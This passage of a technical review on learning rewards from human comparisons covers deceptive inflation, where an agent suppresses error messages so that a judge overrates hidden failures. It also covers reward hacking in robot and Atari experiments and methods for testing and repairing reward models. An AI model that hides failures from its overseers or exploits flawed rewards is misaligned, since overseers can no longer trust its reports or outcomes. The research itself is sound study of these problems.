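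Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem mathematically. They assume that the judge observes only part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and compares runs by their expected returns under that belief. If $o(\tau)$ is what the judge observes of run $\tau$, and $B(\tau'\mid o)$ is the probability that the judge gives to run $\tau'$ after observing $o$, then the apparent return is

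$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid o(\tau))\,G(\tau'),$$

where $G$ is the true return. When each run always produces the same observations, the usual method with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$.

Their main result concerns a policy that is best under the apparent return but not under the true return. Compared with a truly best policy that does not maximise the apparent return, it must show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better by increasing how much the judge overestimates its runs. In *overjustification*, the policy reduces how much the judge underestimates its runs but lowers the true return, as when an agent fills a log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. These definitions concern the effect on the judge's estimates, so a policy can meet them without intending to deceive.

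Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation doesn't appear in the log, the person can't tell whether it failed silently or the agent never attempted it.

Suppose, using invented values, that a visible failure is worth −2, a hidden failure −3, and no attempt 0. A person who thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability $p$ values it at $-3p$, so they prefer it to a visible error whenever $p$ is below two thirds. At $p=0.5$, the hidden failure appears to be worth −1.5, although it is the worst outcome. A successful installation looks the same whether or not errors are suppressed, so always suppressing them does not lower the agent's apparent return. In a small simulation by Lang and colleagues, the trained agent switched between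 hiding errors and installing normally where their theory predicted.

Knowing exactly what the judge believes would help but may not be enough. Skalse and colleagues give a guarantee that unlimited comparisons determine the best policy, but Lang and colleagues show that it can fail when observations are partial, even if the learning method uses the correct belief $B$. This happens because the comparisons stay the same when the true returns change by amounts that average to zero under the judge's belief for every possible observation.

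In the software example, the comparisons determine only the average value of a success with suppressed errors and a success without them. If the judge considers the two equally likely and the average is 5, both may be worth 5, or the success with suppressed errors may be worth 15 and the other −5. A reward model with the second pair of values would encourage the agent to hide errors, and more comparisons by the same judge could not correct it.

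Lang and colleagues used four versions of their examples to test a learning method that accounts for the judge's beliefs. It found the best policy in three of them, while the standard method found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the comparisons would not determine the reward in that version either.

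## Whether testing a reward model can reveal the fault

Tien and colleagues exposed the faults in their reward models by training policies and grading them with the true reward. Outside a simulator, engineers have no true reward to grade with, and a robot trained on a bad reward can hurt someone. They would therefore like to find the fault before training a policy, using only the reward model and a set of comparisons.

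Held-out accuracy is the usual test, but in the main robot experiment, policies trained with reward models that scored 93% to 98% failed. Experiments with imperfect judges show that this test can also rank the worse of two reward models higher.

### Four imperfect judges

The final version of the robot study simulates four judges, each with a different weakness. If the same judge also labels the held-out comparisons, each weakness affects the test differently.

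| Judge | How the judge labels a pair | Effect on the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Picks the better run with the Bradley–Terry probability, so most errors fall on close pairs | Even the true reward scores below 100% |
| Myopic | Gives late steps more weight than early ones | The held-out labels share the bias, so the test can't show it |
| Skipping | Gives no label when neither run is good enough to judge | Bad behaviour is missing from both training and test |
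| Mistaken | Reverses the correct label with a fixed probability, however large the gap | Even the true reward loses a fixed share of the comparisons |

Suppose that a judge with a myopic bias gives each step a tenth less weight than the step after it. In a 200-step run, the last ten steps then carry 65% of the total weight. The judge may prefer a robot that spills food early and finishes neatly to one that feeds the person and then withdraws clumsily. A reward model that learns these preferences will do well when tested on new labels from the same judge.

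Bradley–Terry training assumes a stochastic judge, who picks the worse of two runs 0.7% of the time when their true rewards differ by 5. If the model predicts this difference correctly, each wrong label pulls on the weights with strength 0.993, and each correct label pulls the other way with strength 0.007. The two pulls cancel on average, so they don't move the model away from the true reward.

If a judge reverses 5% of all labels, the opposing effects of correct and reversed labels on training cancel only when the model gives the better run a probability of 95%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9. Training therefore pushes the gap towards 2.9 whether the true gap is 5 or 50, and fitting both requires distorting the reward.

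### A more accurate model and a worse policy

Tien and colleagues found that noisy labels led to worse policies even when the errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Distractors and noise together did more damage than either alone. When judges compare the same runs repeatedly, the frequency of Bradley–Terry errors indicates the size of the reward gap. But in the robot study each pair has only one label, so an error looks the same as a real preference.

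Validation accuracy did not reveal the damage. Some models with 99.5% accuracy produced policies that earned less true reward and succeeded less often than those from models with 98.5% accuracy and less training data. Choosing between these models by accuracy would have led to the worse policy. On a set the size of the study's test set (1,770 comparisons), the two accuracies correspond to about 9 and 27 errors.

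Increasing the amount of noisy data made the policy worse in Reacher. The October 2022 version of the study attributed this to a rising share of wrong labels, arguing that as the data set grows without becoming more diverse, the runs become more alike and the judge confuses more of them. In the final version, the measured share of wrong labels was nearly constant, at 2.7% and 2.9%.

A larger set contains more wrong labels, but their share should stay the same, because the experimenters drew all the runs from the same mixture of policies and compared every pair. The average pair is therefore as hard to judge in a large set as in a small one.

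The decline may not come from noise, because in the main experiment the Reacher policy trained on error-free labels also did much worse with the largest data set than with the medium one. Noise clearly lowered performance in these experiments, but the explanation for why extra noisy data hurts is weaker than the October version suggests.

### EPIC gives two answers

EPIC compares the learned and true rewards step by step, so it might reveal errors that held-out accuracy misses. It gives a distance, and a smaller distance means a closer match. Tien and colleagues calculated this distance for two Feeding models, each averaged over three seeds.

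| States used for the comparison | Model trained on noisy labels | Model trained on error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| States in the comparison data | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| States reached in policy training | 0.164 | 0.130 |

The noisy model appears closer to the true reward on the comparison data, but it is further away on the states that matter for the policy. An engineer who measured the distance before training the policy would again have chosen the wrong model. Getting the right answer requires a trained policy, which the engineer hoped to avoid training.

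However, the reversal is small. All four distances correspond to correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, and the study doesn't report how much they vary across seeds. The order could change with other seeds, so the result is stronger evidence that EPIC can mislead when computed on the comparison data than that noise always produces this pattern.

In addition, testing a reward model on a trained policy's states gives an answer only for that policy. The fully informed Feeding model has a distance of 0.165 on the comparison data in both tables, but its distance on the policy's states is 0.309 in the hidden-food experiment and 0.130 in the other table. If both tables describe the same model, 0.309 and 0.130 must come from states that different policies reached.

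Distribution shift is no better as a warning sign. Noisy labels increased the symmetric KL divergence in three of the four cases measured, including Feeding with distractors, where it rose from 4.7 to 13.2. The exception was Reacher with the largest data set, where it fell from 7.4 to 6.7. Of the Reacher models trained on noisy labels, the one with more data had the lower divergence (6.7 against 8.9) but produced the worse policy.

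### When low error permits a bad policy

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for the general point that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true return that an agent loses by following a policy instead of the best one. The regret of $\hat\pi$, the best policy under the learned reward, is $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward and $J$ is the average true return.

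A short calculation shows when low error does give low regret. Suppose that the learned reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at *every* state and action, and that a run lasts $T$ steps. With $\hat J$ for the average learned return,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\le 2\varepsilon T.$$

The first and last brackets are each at most $\varepsilon T$, because the error at each step is at most $\varepsilon$. The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy has a higher learned return than $\hat\pi$. In a 200-step feeding run, an error of at most 0.1 per step could lower the true return by no more than 40 points.

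A test on recorded data measures only the average error over those recordings, so the error in a rare state can be much larger. If the average error is $\varepsilon$ and a state makes up a share $p$ of the data, the error in that state can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. If the state never appears in the data ($p=0$), the test puts no limit on the error there.

In an invented example, a robot leaves a spoon in one of three places. The true reward is 1 at the mouth, 0.5 in front of the face and 0 behind the head. Half the recordings in the data end at the mouth, and most of the rest end in front of the face. The learned reward is correct for those two places but slightly above 1 behind the head, so the robot always leaves the spoon there and its regret is 1, the largest possible. The accuracy column covers random pairs of recordings that end in different places.

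| Share of data behind the head | Average error of this learned reward | Its held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | just over 0.2 | 48% |
| 1% | just over 0.01 | 96.1% |
| 0.1% | just over 0.001 | 99.6% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

A learned reward can rate the space behind the head above the mouth only if its errors at those two places add up to at least 1. These errors raise the average error least when they occur at the place that the data rarely show. If 1% of the data come from behind the head, an average error below 0.01 therefore guarantees that the robot won't go there. If only 0.1% do, the same average error doesn't rule it out, because an error of 1 behind the head would add only 0.001 to the average.

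If the data include every outcome, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but how low depends on how rare the worst outcome is in the data. For any error limit fixed in advance, there is a data set in which the bad outcome is so rare that a reward model can meet the limit and still lead to a bad policy. Collecting more data in the same proportions measures the average error more precisely but does not change how small an error can still allow a bad policy.

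The example concerns what a test can rule out and doesn't predict what a real network will learn. But the accuracy in the 1% row is close to the Reacher model's 96.6%, so that figure rules out little.

### Other ways to compare rewards

The guarantee that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC has the same weakness. Its constant $K$ must be at least 100 if the policy always takes a transition that makes up 1% of the coverage distribution. They also point out that no distance between rewards can guarantee that a policy will be bad in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return, and even a terrible reward causes no regret.

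Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC more sharply, showing that it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as they define it. This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee, which covers only exactly optimal policies, because their definition covers any pair of policies. The difference matters because reinforcement learning usually stops short of the optimum.

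Their alternative, a family of distances also called STARC, gives both bounds. It treats two rewards as equal whenever they rank all policies the same way, which EPIC does not always do. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance. A reward of 2 for one state and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 1 for both, so the difference can't affect which policy is better. STARC removes this difference before comparing the rewards, but this requires knowing how the environment moves from state to state.

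Calculating either distance requires a true reward, which is missing in the cases where people most need reward learning. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other instead, arguing that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct if different methods produced them. This would help against errors specific to one training run, but less against a gap in the training data that all the models share. For example, every model trained on recordings from in front of the face may extend the same trend past the mouth.

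Another approach replaces the true reward with a person's ranking. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well the order that a reward function gives to a set of trajectories, or distributions of them, agrees with a human order. It uses Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation. If there are no ties and the reward orders a share $a$ of the pairs correctly, the coefficient is

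$$\tau=a-(1-a)=2a-1.$$

Without ties, the coefficient is pairwise accuracy on a different scale, so an accuracy of 96.6% gives a coefficient of 0.93. Computing it on the same trajectories therefore can't reveal anything that accuracy misses.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient in place of policy training, which is resource-intensive in its environments. It argues that the coefficient is a strong measure if the trajectories are numerous and diverse enough, because it reflects how a reward ranks all of them and not only the top few. That is sensible for a reward that people will use for several purposes, but the top few matter most for policy training. Training steers the policy toward the spoon behind the head, even though it is a single bad ranking among thousands of good ones.

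### Looking inside the reward model

Inspecting a reward model could in principle reveal a fault that no recording shows. For example, Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward from the screen in two Atari games where points are the true reward. They then blurred one region of the screen at a time to see which regions affected the prediction. The ball's position mattered most in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, while the score display mattered most in Seaquest, a submarine game.

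The difference comes from when each game updates its score display. Seaquest updates the score on the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by noticing that the digits have changed. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help predict the reward. When the experimenters removed the display, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became very noisy.

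The inspection correctly showed what the Seaquest model relied on, but it was a poor guide to how well policies would perform. The table gives the true scores of policies trained on each reward.

| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
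| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |

Without the display, the Seaquest policy trained on the noisy reward came closer to the one trained on the true reward than it had with the display. The Breakout model attended to the ball, as a sound model should, but its policies did worse by this measure. The policies trained on the true reward also scored lower without the display, so removing it affected more than the reward model.

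Michaud and colleagues explain that ordinary inspection methods treat every change in a reward model's output as equally important. Swapping the rewards of the two best states barely changes the outputs but can completely change what the agent does. Multiplying all rewards by 100 has no effect on the best policy, even though every output changes. They warn that an inspection that finds no fault may create a false sense of security. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) raises a related doubt about saliency maps of agents and proposes testing the explanations people draw from them by changing the environment.

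The saliency maps in the robot study also came too late for an early test, because Tien and colleagues computed them over runs by the trained policy. One can compute such maps without a policy, but only at states that someone supplies. For Feeding, someone would have had to construct a state with the spoon behind the head.

A handmade test can be very small if it reverses a suspected correlation. In the water-carrying task from Chen and colleagues, one would pair a run that ends at the goal with rippling water against a run that stops elsewhere with calm water. A model that rewards calm water would get every such pair wrong, so ten pairs would be ample. Ten thousand ordinary pairs might reveal nothing. (Colour-swapped test sets apply the same idea to irrelevant visual features.)

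Someone has to suspect a correlation before they can test for it. Michaud and colleagues wrote their test inputs by hand, while *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) generates altered trajectories automatically to show how the reward changes. This saves labour, but a person still has to examine the results and recognise which changes are wrong.

### Does accuracy predict anything?

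Accuracy still has some value as a test, despite the evidence so far. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of the resulting policies, in a test covering three simulated tasks. The reward models score a robot's progress from 1 to 5 based on a video, and accuracy here means a small average difference from the correct score.

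The result is easier to reconcile with the robot study because Lee and colleagues included a general model with no training on the task and several versions from different stages of training. Accuracy can distinguish a poor model from a decent one even if it can't distinguish two models near the top. The policies in their study had also learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning began, so they started with sensible behaviour rather than having to discover it from scratch.

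Studies of language models have found a similar split. *R-Align* (2026) compared reward models with label accuracies between 73% and 76% and found that accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained on them. Such a narrow range makes a correlation harder to see, but a score that also checks the reasons a model gives for its choices had a correlation of 0.95 on the same data. The comparison includes models that the paper proposes, so the result needs confirmation on models from elsewhere.

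Whether a test reveals the fault also depends on how hard the reward is optimised. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, predicted best-of-N results well across 113 models. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

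Best-of-$N$ limits how much more often a flaw in the reward model can be exploited. It picks from $N$ answers that the language model wrote, so it can multiply the probability of any answer by at most $N$. With 16 samples, an exploit that appears once in a million answers is still chosen less than once in 60,000 times. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can turn a one-in-a-million answer into the usual one.

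*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its scores correlate more closely with performance in both uses than scores on other test sets do. But in *Nemotron-Cascade*'s (2025) experiments, a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to a better policy, and a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more.

Accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy, even when the reward is sound. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores. A less accurate model with larger differences between scores can then improve the policy faster. The slow improvement is a failure of optimisation rather than reward misidentification.

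### Scoring the starting policy's own failures

Luo and colleagues propose testing whether a reward model scores a particular type of failure higher than the behaviour that the failure would replace. This test worked in all nine of their studies.

In the main task, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Opening the upper drawer instead is a *wrong-object failure*. The reward model, Robometer, scores a run from camera images and a written instruction. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's signal for task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

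An engineer who watched only the success rate would have been pleased. Robometer's accuracy looked good too. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but a random success outscored a random *wrong-object* failure only 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average,

$$0.85\approx 0.17\times 0.54+0.83\times 0.91,$$

because about 17% of the failures opened the wrong drawer. The rest mostly made little progress, and Robometer recognised them easily.

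Luo and colleagues predict the effect of training using a standard result about policies that maximise reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The ideal policy multiplies the starting policy's probability of each run by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a common factor, where $r$ is the run's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Under a strong penalty, a type of run becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average for all runs.

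Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all runs, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose that every run has the average score for its type and that $1/\beta=2$.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Multiplier $e^{2r}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
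| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

Successes have the highest score, but wrong-drawer runs also grow at the expense of the other failures. After training, the measured shares were about 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer runs, so even this crude version comes fairly close.

The test therefore needs only runs from the starting policy. Someone labels the outcome of each run and compares the average scores for each outcome. This took 120 to 512 runs in the experiments, whereas training once took 5,040. Luo and colleagues made seven of their nine predictions before training. One prediction concerned a task in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks competed directly with correct stacks. In one arrangement, Robometer gave decoy stacks 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and training raised decoy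 stacks from 20% to 69% of runs. In two other arrangements, correct stacks scored higher, and decoy stacks disappeared.

The drawer problem also appeared on a physical robot. Policies trained on Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on task completion. Success rates were similar, at 17.5% and 20.0%.

These results also qualify the correlation in *RoboReward*. When Luo and colleagues trained policies with that paper's 8-billion-parameter reward model, success rose by 5.9 points, but wrong-object failures rose by 11.6. A reward model can therefore be accurate enough to raise the success rate and still make a specific mistake more common, which a study that measures only success will not detect.

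The test can score only what the starting policy already does. Opening the wrong drawer made up 14% of the first policy's runs, so there were plenty of examples. The Reacher arm's fast spin and the spoon behind the head were rare or absent before training on the learned reward. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that full training also creates new behaviour, for which their formula is only a first approximation. To apply the test to the feeding robot, someone would have to think of the spoon behind the head, record it deliberately and score the recording with the reward model.

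## Whether new comparisons, or staying near the data, cures it

If reward models fail because the data leave out states that the policy reaches, engineers can either ask a judge for new comparisons of the policy's own behaviour or keep the policy close to the behaviour already in the data. Older experiments with video games favour new comparisons. Tien and colleagues tried both on their robot tasks, and neither produced a good policy.

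### Reward models that stopped learning

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the policies did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. An untrained player loses most of its points, so early clips presumably contain many lost balls and few winning shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and that human feedback should continue while the policy learns.

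The recordings in the robot study are better than this, because they include expert runs. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports a closer test. The agents first imitated human players of nine Atari games, then trained on a learned reward for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After each round, a simulated judge compared new clips of the agent's play, and the reward model trained on the enlarged data. The judge gave 500 labels before the first round and 6,300 during the rest of training. By the paper's formula, the labelling rate fell from about 50 labels a round at first to about 5 at the end.

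Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the true score collapsed.

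This result is surprising because the frozen model had been trained on labels from its first agent's play from beginning to end, and that agent had succeeded. The second agent learned along a different path and exposed errors that the first had not. New comparisons seem to protect the training run in which they are collected, but they don't necessarily produce a reward that is safe to reuse.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's corrections. When an exploit becomes common in the agent's play, it appears in the clips and the judge labels it unfavorably. The researchers saw temporary drops in score with online labels, but exploitation persisted only when the reward was frozen. Another possible explanation is that a reward that keeps changing gives the agent less time to settle on any one exploit. Continuing to retrain the reward model on old labels alone would distinguish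 the two explanations.

Online labels also didn't make the learned reward as good as the true one. In Hero, agents scored about 35,000 with the learned reward and 106,000 with the true reward. In Seaquest, they scored 500 with the learned reward and 12,400 with the true one. In Pong and Private Eye, agents scored higher with the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues caution that the comparison is uneven, because the judge saw less than 1% of the agent's experience.

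Human judges may also use criteria that differ from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. More comparisons from the same judge would have reinforced these rewards.

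### Fifty rounds of new comparisons for the robots

Tien and colleagues started with a reward model and a policy trained in the usual way. In each round they recorded ten trajectories from the current policy, then labelled every pair among the ten and every pair of a new trajectory with an original one. They added these comparisons to the data and trained the reward model for ten more passes and the policy for 100 more iterations. After 50 rounds, the reward model's error on test comparisons was very low, but the policy's true reward and success were still poor.

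The test was not small if one counts labels. The table gives the arithmetic for each of the study's three data sets.

| Original trajectories | Original comparisons | New comparisons per round | New comparisons after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 445 | 22,250 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 1,245 | 62,250 |
| 324 | 52,326 | 3,285 | 164,250 |

Even with the largest initial set of comparisons, new ones would outnumber old ones after 16 rounds. The Atari agents had 6,800 labels in total. Each new comparison should also have a large effect, because a pair that the model confidently gets wrong changes the weights far more than one it already orders correctly.

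The conflict with earlier work is strongest in Reacher, because Christiano and colleagues used that task too. With 700 comparisons by a human judge, fewer than the smallest set in the robot study, their policy nearly matched one trained on the true reward.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on torque because a person can't see torque in a video, which made their reward simpler. They averaged the outputs of three networks, which reduces errors peculiar to one of them. They also began collecting labels when the policy was untrained, and used a quarter of the labels on untrained behaviour. Their reward model could therefore lose a mistaken preference for speed before the policy had learned to spin. Tien and colleagues let the policy exploit the faulty reward first, then tried to correct both the reward and the policy.

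The length of the recordings may also matter in the care tasks. Christiano and colleagues showed judges 1.5-second clips, whereas a feeding run lasts 20 seconds. If a clip shows only the spoon behind the head, a bad label applies directly to that behaviour, while a bad label on a whole run could equally be about spilled food or a slow approach. Clips shouldn't be too short, though, because Christiano and colleagues found that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result.

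The number of rounds is probably a better measure of the robot test's size than the number of labels. Ten runs from one policy tend to resemble each other, so the judge sees roughly one new kind of error per round. If the model corrects that error and the policy moves on to the next, 50 rounds can correct about 50 errors. The Atari experiments had 500 rounds. Nobody knows how many exploitable errors a reward on 40 inputs contains.

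It is also unclear how far the policy could change between rounds, because Tien and colleagues give the length of a round in "iterations", an ambiguous term. Elsewhere in their paper, it refers to single time steps. Each round would then have given the policy half a feeding run of practice, which is practically nothing. An iteration is more likely to be one cycle of the learning algorithm. A cycle uses 19,200 steps in the care tasks, so a round would have lasted nearly two million steps, about twice the policy's original training.

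The diagnosis is also incomplete, because the conclusion about the iterative test doesn't rest on the study's third check, whether the reward model scores the failing policy above the true-reward policy. After a million steps of spinning, a policy might keep spinning for a while even under a corrected reward, because it rarely tries anything else. Training a fresh policy on the final reward model would show whether the old policy or the reward model was at fault, although the frozen Atari models suggest that a fresh policy could find new exploits.

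Tien and colleagues call the test a preliminary exploration, and they still expect that active and iterative data collection may alleviate some of the problems. The result is good evidence that a few rounds of data from the policy's own runs won't quickly repair a bad reward, but it doesn't settle whether earlier, shorter and more frequent comparisons would prevent one.

### Confusing Minigrid

Collecting new behaviour may be expensive or dangerous, so Chen and colleagues asked whether better questions about existing recordings would help. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six small grid worlds, each with a planted correlation.

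Three of the tasks use the glass of water whose ripples calm when the agent stops, as it does at the goal. In Empty, the agent only has to reach the goal cell. Lava adds a row of cells that take 1 point from the agent each time it stands on them. Dynamic Obstacles adds objects that appear at random and can force the agent to stop early, so its recordings are more likely to include calm water away from the goal.

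In the other three tasks, the correlation holds in 90% of training situations and disappears in testing. In Lava-Position, the goal is usually in one position; in Go to Door, the correct door is usually in the upper wall; and in Fetch, the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow.

The recordings come from a nearly random policy, an expert policy and one in between. Chen and colleagues limited low-return runs to 10% of the data, reasoning that serious failures are too damaging in practice to record often. This limit makes the confusion worse, because the runs that stop short of the goal are the ones that show calm water without success.

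### Choosing trajectories and ranking them

The IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain) algorithm selects informative trajectories and places them in a single ranked list. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. Sampling from this distribution gives several slightly different reward models, all plausible given the labels so far.

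For each candidate trajectory, IMPEC estimates how much its place in the list would reveal about the weights. Let $P_i(\psi)$ be the probability that sampled network $i$ gives to rank $\psi$, and let $\bar P(\psi)$ be the average over all $M$ networks. The information gain is approximately

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{\psi}P_i(\psi)\log_2\frac{P_i(\psi)}{\bar P(\psi)}.$$

The gain is high when each network is confident but the networks disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list has only two places and that one recording shows an agent standing still far from the goal. A network that rewards calm water gives the recording a 90% chance of the top place, and a network that rewards the goal gives it 10%. The gain is 0.53 bits, so the recording is worth asking about. If both networks gave it 50%, both would be unsure, but the gain would be zero because the answer wouldn't help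 to choose between them.

IMPEC then finds the new trajectory's place in the list by asking the judge to compare it with trajectories already there. It starts near the place the reward model predicts, so it needs fewer comparisons. Trajectories that the judge considers equal share a place. IMPEC then adds a label for every pair that the new trajectory forms with the rest of the list, since any trajectory better than the one just above the new trajectory must also be better than the new trajectory.

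The list holds at most 30 trajectories. Thirty trajectories without ties form 435 pairs. A sorting procedure that halves the list at each question needs at most 119 judgments to rank them. The gain was smaller in practice. In Lava-Position, 600 judgments produced 791 labelled pairs with IMPEC and 594 with the standard method of comparing random pairs.

| Task | Standard method, true return | IMPEC, true return | p-value |
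|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

Compared with the standard method, IMPEC raised the average return in Lava from 8.70 to 17.65 and reduced the standard deviation over the five seeds from 12.83 to 1.97. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how often the reward model learns the wrong goal. Given the same recordings, some runs of the standard method learned to reward the goal and others learned to reward calm water.

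Go to Door showed almost no gain, and every method did badly there. The comparison includes only policies trained on learned rewards, so the low returns may partly reflect how hard the task is for reinforcement learning.

The statistical support is weak, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gain at least this large if the methods were equally good. Only Lava-Position has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and its 0.01 is weaker evidence as one of six results than it would be alone. In a separate experiment with 25 seeds, IMPEC failed in 2 runs and the standard method in 6. The paper gives a p-value of 0.082 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives about 0.12.

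That experiment also tested IMPEC with parts removed. It failed in 4 of 25 runs without information gain and in 6 without the ranked list, the same number as the standard method. Choosing informative pairs therefore didn't reduce failures by itself, and in the main results it lowered the average return in four of the six tasks. The failure counts are too small to show how much each part contributes, but they don't support the idea that asking about uncertain cases is enough.

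Asking more questions did help. When Chen and colleagues gave the standard method 900 random comparisons, some runs still failed, but with 1,500 its results were about as consistent as IMPEC's. They describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only its 150 ordinary pairs. IMPEC asked another 150 questions to build the list, so the standard method needed five times as many answers from the judge. In the robot study, larger data sets did not cure the problem. The grid-world recordings probably contain some runs that contradict the false goal, and a large enough random sample includes enough of them to help.

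IMPEC also depends on such runs, because it only chooses among existing recordings. If no agent ever stood still away from the goal, no question could distinguish calm water from success. The ranked list makes the method sensitive to errors too, because one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong half of the list, and IMPEC then derives a dozen or more wrong labels from it. Chen and colleagues kept noise low in their experiments and mention this sensitivity as a limitation.

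### Questions for a model that is confidently wrong

Others have also had mixed results when choosing questions by uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which their networks' predictions differed, and this impaired performance in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found the method no better than random selection. One reason may be that networks trained on the same recordings can make the same error, so their predictions don't differ where a question is most needed.

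*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this false confidence. Its robot learns from demonstrations before it asks anything. The robot scores behaviour by a weighted sum of listed features, such as the distance to a stove or a person. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee may focus on the laptop and forget about their own distance from the cup. The demonstrations then suggest a weight for that distance that doesn't reflect what the person wants.

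Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups and edit the robot's beliefs about their weights. The robot keeps its belief about features that the person demonstrated well. For neglected features, which a statistical test identifies from the demonstrations, it resets its belief so that every weight is equally plausible. For irrelevant features, which a language model identifies, it assumes that the weights are close to zero. The robot then chooses its questions by information gain, so it asks about pairs of trajectories that differ in the neglected features, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is there.

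In simulated scenes with four irrelevant objects each, this method beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. A study with people also found a significant improvement. An earlier method, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), relied on people to give more demonstrations of the neglected features, which is more work than choosing between two options.

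This success fits the coverage view, but it comes from an easier problem. The robot has a list of suitable features and only has to learn their weights. If the list for Feeding contained the signed difference between spoon and mouth but not the distance, no weights would give the right reward, whatever the robot asked. The method also needs help from outside the data to decide which objects are irrelevant. (Another way to get such help is to ask judges for the reasons behind their choices, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does.)

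Another approach adds ties, pairs of responses that are equal in quality but differ in a spurious feature such as length, to the training data. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper starts from a theoretical result that reliance on spurious features can persist even with unlimited data from the same source, and it uses ties to counter that reliance.

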